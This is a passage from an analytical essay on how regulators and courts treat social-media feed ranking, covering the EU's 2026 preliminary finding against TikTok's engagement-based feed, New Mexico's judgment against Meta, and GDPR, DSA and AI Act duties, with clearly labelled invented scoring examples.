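The November case dealt more directly with ranking. On 6 November, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding of breach against TikTok's "For You" feed (press release IP/26/2361). The more a user interacts with a subject, the more of it the feed recommends, and the Commission said this can harm people when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that, as far as they knew, no regulator had taken this kind of action against engagement-based ranking before. Martin reports that officials deliberately studied videos that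 were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which may be harmless individually but damaging when a user sees hundreds of them.

The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports that the European Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, rely more on users' explicit preferences, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. The Commission says viewing time currently takes priority over a user's choice to see less of something.

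An invented formula shows how that could happen. Suppose a feed gives each video one point for every ten seconds of predicted watch time and subtracts two points if the user has rejected the topic. If the user has rejected weight-loss videos, one with a predicted watch time of 40 seconds scores 4 − 2 = 2. A cooking video with a predicted watch time of 15 seconds scores 1.5, so the weight-loss video still comes first, even though the button lowered its score.

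*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control". The Commission says that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. Independent research by Kaplan and colleagues gives each side some support, since they found that the button had a sizable effect that did not always last. However, they tested cooking, fitness and betting, not sadness or body image. The Commission analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, but it keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. TikTok may examine the Commission's file, but outside researchers cannot yet judge who is right.

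The criticism of TikTok's risk assessment is easier to check, because TikTok published the assessment. Isola shows that the company had already recognized the danger of repeated exposure in its 2025 report, where it called it "Concentrated Content". TikTok grouped this danger with others, such as dangerous challenges and social comparison, under "Online Engagement Risks", and rated the whole category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

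TikTok's main safeguard is its "dispersion" models, which are supposed to break up runs of similar videos. The report does not specify how much repetition they allow. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that do not break the rules, so removals cannot show whether it works. TikTok also reports how many people use its controls, but not how the controls change their feeds. Without a measure of repetition, the company could not have known whether the risk was medium.

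None of these findings is final. TikTok can respond in writing, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a reported 2025 revenue target of up to $186 billion for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. The maximum fine based on that figure would be about $11 billion.

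### What the New Mexico court would not order

American courts have been willing to blame the design of social media for harm but reluctant to order a redesign. In December 2023 New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. The New Mexico Department of Justice says the suit targeted Meta's conduct "in designing and maintaining its products", not what users had posted. New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes two phases: a jury trial over unfair business practices and a trial before a judge over whether Meta had created a public nuisance.

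In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the two platforms were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million. This money goes into a fund, although some reports called it a fine. IAPP compares it to paying for an environmental cleanup. According to PPC Land, $420 million is for treatment and $90 million for screening and assessment.

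The judge also ordered changes to the product for users under 18 in New Mexico. They may spend no more than 90 hours a month in total on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and must stop most notifications at night and during school hours. The Associated Press also reported "mandatory warnings". According to PPC Land's more detailed account, these are screens that link to safety information and must appear at least weekly for minors, and daily during the first month for new users under 18.

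The monthly limit works out to about three hours a day. Meta's internal data showed that the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers on Facebook spent at least 290 minutes a day there, or about 145 hours in a 30-day month. The limit would cut their time by more than a third. A teenager who spends two hours a day on the apps would stay under the limit and see a feed ranked as before.

Biedscheid refused every request to change the recommendation algorithms, partly because of how the state had written its proposals, which his order describes as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". The larger obstacles were the First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, and Section 230, a federal law that largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'* (2026) quotes the judge's finding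 that the requested changes would "directly alter and limit the manner in which platform content is displayed".

The judge also let Meta keep infinite scroll and autoplay, while accepting that they contribute to problematic use. The judge reasoned that other companies use the same features, so restricting only Meta would put it at an unreasonable disadvantage, and that industry-wide changes "require legislative or executive branch action" (Hendrix, 2026, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). The judge also rejected an independent child safety monitor.

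The table compares the order with the changes that the Commission wants from TikTok.

| Part of the service | European Commission, preliminary view | New Mexico court |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking signals | Drop viewing time and rely more on explicit preferences | No change |
| Infinite scroll | Disable over time | No change |
| Time spent | Effective breaks, including at night | 90 hours a month for minors |
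| Display and controls | Controls that are easier to find and use | Like counts hidden from minors by default |
| Checks | Regular testing of the algorithm | Written status reports twice a year |

Biedscheid held that Section 230 does not protect Meta from the lawsuit, because the lawsuit is about design, but that the statute probably prevents a court from ordering a different design. Meta must therefore pay for treating harm that its ranking may continue to cause. The order may still affect the ranking indirectly, because hiding like counts could change which posts teenagers like, and those likes enter the training data. A monthly limit also leaves Meta with less to gain from keeping its heaviest young users watching.

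Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that the psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley was disappointed that the scrolling and recommendation features remained but welcomed the hidden like counts. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told them that the evidence against each feature will look weaker when researchers test that feature alone, because the features cause harm in combination. If so, courts that judge each feature separately may find too little proof against any of them. Meta has said it will appeal.

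In a separate case in March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded a woman $6 million in damages against Meta and Google. According to Fine Day Radio, she alleged that the companies had negligently designed products that harmed users' mental health. The verdict is under appeal. Her lawyer said that individuals find it even harder than states do to get a court to order changes. Damages affect a design only by making it expensive, and Meta earns $6 million from advertising about every 13 minutes, based on PPC Land's figures for the second quarter of 2026. Many such verdicts would put more financial pressure on the companies to change their designs.

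American courts might stop treating ranking this way. The day before the New Mexico decision, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech. That case concerned a law the state legislature had passed, and Biedscheid thought legislatures should make such rules.

### Duties that apply before launch

The European and New Mexico cases both concerned products that had been running for years, but some laws apply earlier. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, made "privacy by design" a legal duty. An organization that decides how to use personal data must build in protections both when it chooses its methods and while it uses the data. By default, it may process only the data it needs for each purpose. It may consider cost and the state of the technology when deciding which protections are appropriate.

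In September 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly for breaching the duty in Article 25 by making children's accounts public by default. A default is an early design decision that few people change, so it matters more than a setting in a menu. But a rule about defaults doesn't remove the other options. IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that minors can still choose a public account, which lets people without a TikTok account see their videos.

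Article 25 of the GDPR covers how an organization uses personal data, not what its algorithm should aim for. A company could collect only the data its feed needs and still rank posts by predicted anger. The duty also falls on organizations that use the data, while the GDPR only encourages software makers to consider it. In Europe, a hospital that bought a program for selecting patients would have to comply with Article 25, even though the manufacturer had chosen what the program predicts.

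The Digital Services Act covers more kinds of harm. Platforms have to assess risks every year, and also before they introduce a feature that is likely to affect those risks critically. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that paid users in points for watching and liking videos. The Commission opened a case within weeks because TikTok had not assessed the risks first. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The investigation of TikTok's main feed took more than two years to produce preliminary findings. Collingridge would have predicted this difference, but it reflects the value of the product as much as the timing, since TikTok had much less to lose by giving up a new feature in two countries.

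The EU's AI Act also requires developers of systems it classifies as high-risk, including software for targeting job advertisements, to examine their training data for bias and manage risks throughout development. These rules might not have prevented the unequal job advertising that Lambrecht and Tucker found, because that bias came from other advertisers' bids.

The Commission proposed a more direct rule for feeds in September 2026. Its KIDS Act would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Martin reports that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The word "solely" could make it nearly useless, because a platform could comply by adding a survey prediction to its formula with a weight too small to change the order of posts. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring non-engagement signals to have a minimum effect on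 what children see.

### Whether business incentives win

Many supporters of regulation think companies will not build ethics deeply enough into their systems unless the law changes what is profitable. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so any value that shortens their visits reduces revenue, and managers answer for that loss every quarter. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues for clear, binding rules instead of "tinkering around the edges". A Commission official described the November case as "addressing a business model".

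Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two video apps would both prefer calmer feeds, but whichever changes first loses a tenth of its viewing to the other. Each will wait, even if its managers sincerely want the change. A rule that binds both removes the reason to wait. Judge Biedscheid's worry about restricting only Meta reflects the same problem, and it is a better argument for legislation than for leaving the features alone.

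Penalties may be too small to change companies' decisions. Meta's two New Mexico payments come to $942 million, about a day and a half of its advertising revenue. Its shares fell by half a percent after the August order (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). Investors may have already expected the ruling, but they evidently did not think it threatened the business.

A larger fine can also be worth risking. Suppose a safer ranking would cost a company $1 billion a year, a case takes four years, and the company expects a 40% chance of a $5 billion fine. Delaying the change saves $4 billion, while the expected fine is $2 billion. The company gains by waiting unless the fine doubles or becomes twice as likely. An order to change the ranking matters more than the fine here, because it ends the yearly saving.

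But incentives do not always defeat built-in ethics. Some ethical choices eventually benefit the company, as Facebook's two-year test of its quality terms suggested. Facebook also changed how it ranked political posts, although no law required it. Still, incentives seem to limit how far such changes go and how long they last. Facebook later partly reversed its change to political posts, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o. A company is least likely to keep a value that permanently reduces use of its product, such as helping people stop at bedtime.

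### Should regulators choose what a feed optimizes?

People who accept that incentives are a problem may still not want governments to set ranking goals, because deciding which lawful posts people see first is close to deciding what they read. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) objects that officials use the label "product design" to get around the protections for speech. The objection has some merit in the TikTok case, since the Commission chose videos that were legal and within the platform's rules. A government that can limit repeated videos about sadness could later use the same power against videos about its own failures.

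The Commission can answer this objection because it is not asking TikTok to remove anything or favor a point of view. Relying on users' explicit preferences would give viewers more say and the company less. But the objection would apply if regulators began listing subjects that a feed must show less often, and a rule about harmful repetition needs a list of that kind.

Regulators can also pick a bad proxy. If TikTok stops using viewing time, it can still use likes, shares and comments, but Facebook's experience with comments was discouraging. Many people never like or comment on anything, so viewing time may be the main information a feed has about them. Explicit preferences are also flawed, as the registration forms in the French employment trials showed. Pressing "not interested" is more specific than filling in a form and probably more reliable, but a feed also needs information about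 what people want to see.

In the invented feed with the weight-loss video, TikTok's engineers could respect the user's choice and still count viewing time by raising the deduction for a rejected topic from two points to three, which would put the cooking video first by 1.5 to 1. But a weight-loss video with an expected viewing time of 60 seconds would still rank first. If viewing time did not count, no length of watching could outweigh the rejection. The Commission's demand is therefore crude but hard to evade by adjusting a weight. An inspector can also check whether a signal is among a model's inputs more easily than whether its influence is reasonable.

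Regulators could instead set a limit on the result and let the company choose the method. For example, once a user has rejected weight-loss videos, such videos might make up no more than 2% of the next 200 recommendations, however long the user watches them. Isola reads the Digital Services Act in a similar way. Article 35 requires effective measures, which Isola takes to mean, for rabbit holes, reducing how often and for how long people get harmful sequences. A numerical limit would also have met the New Mexico judge's objection that the proposals were vague and unmeasurable, but not the constitutional objection.

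Another advantage of a limit on results is that researchers can test it with automated accounts, without seeing the company's code. Commission officials said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm" for their own testing. But the Commission would have to publish the limit and the method for checking it, and companies could then tune their feeds to pass. Regulators could reduce that risk by publishing the standard but varying the test accounts and topics without disclosing them in advance.
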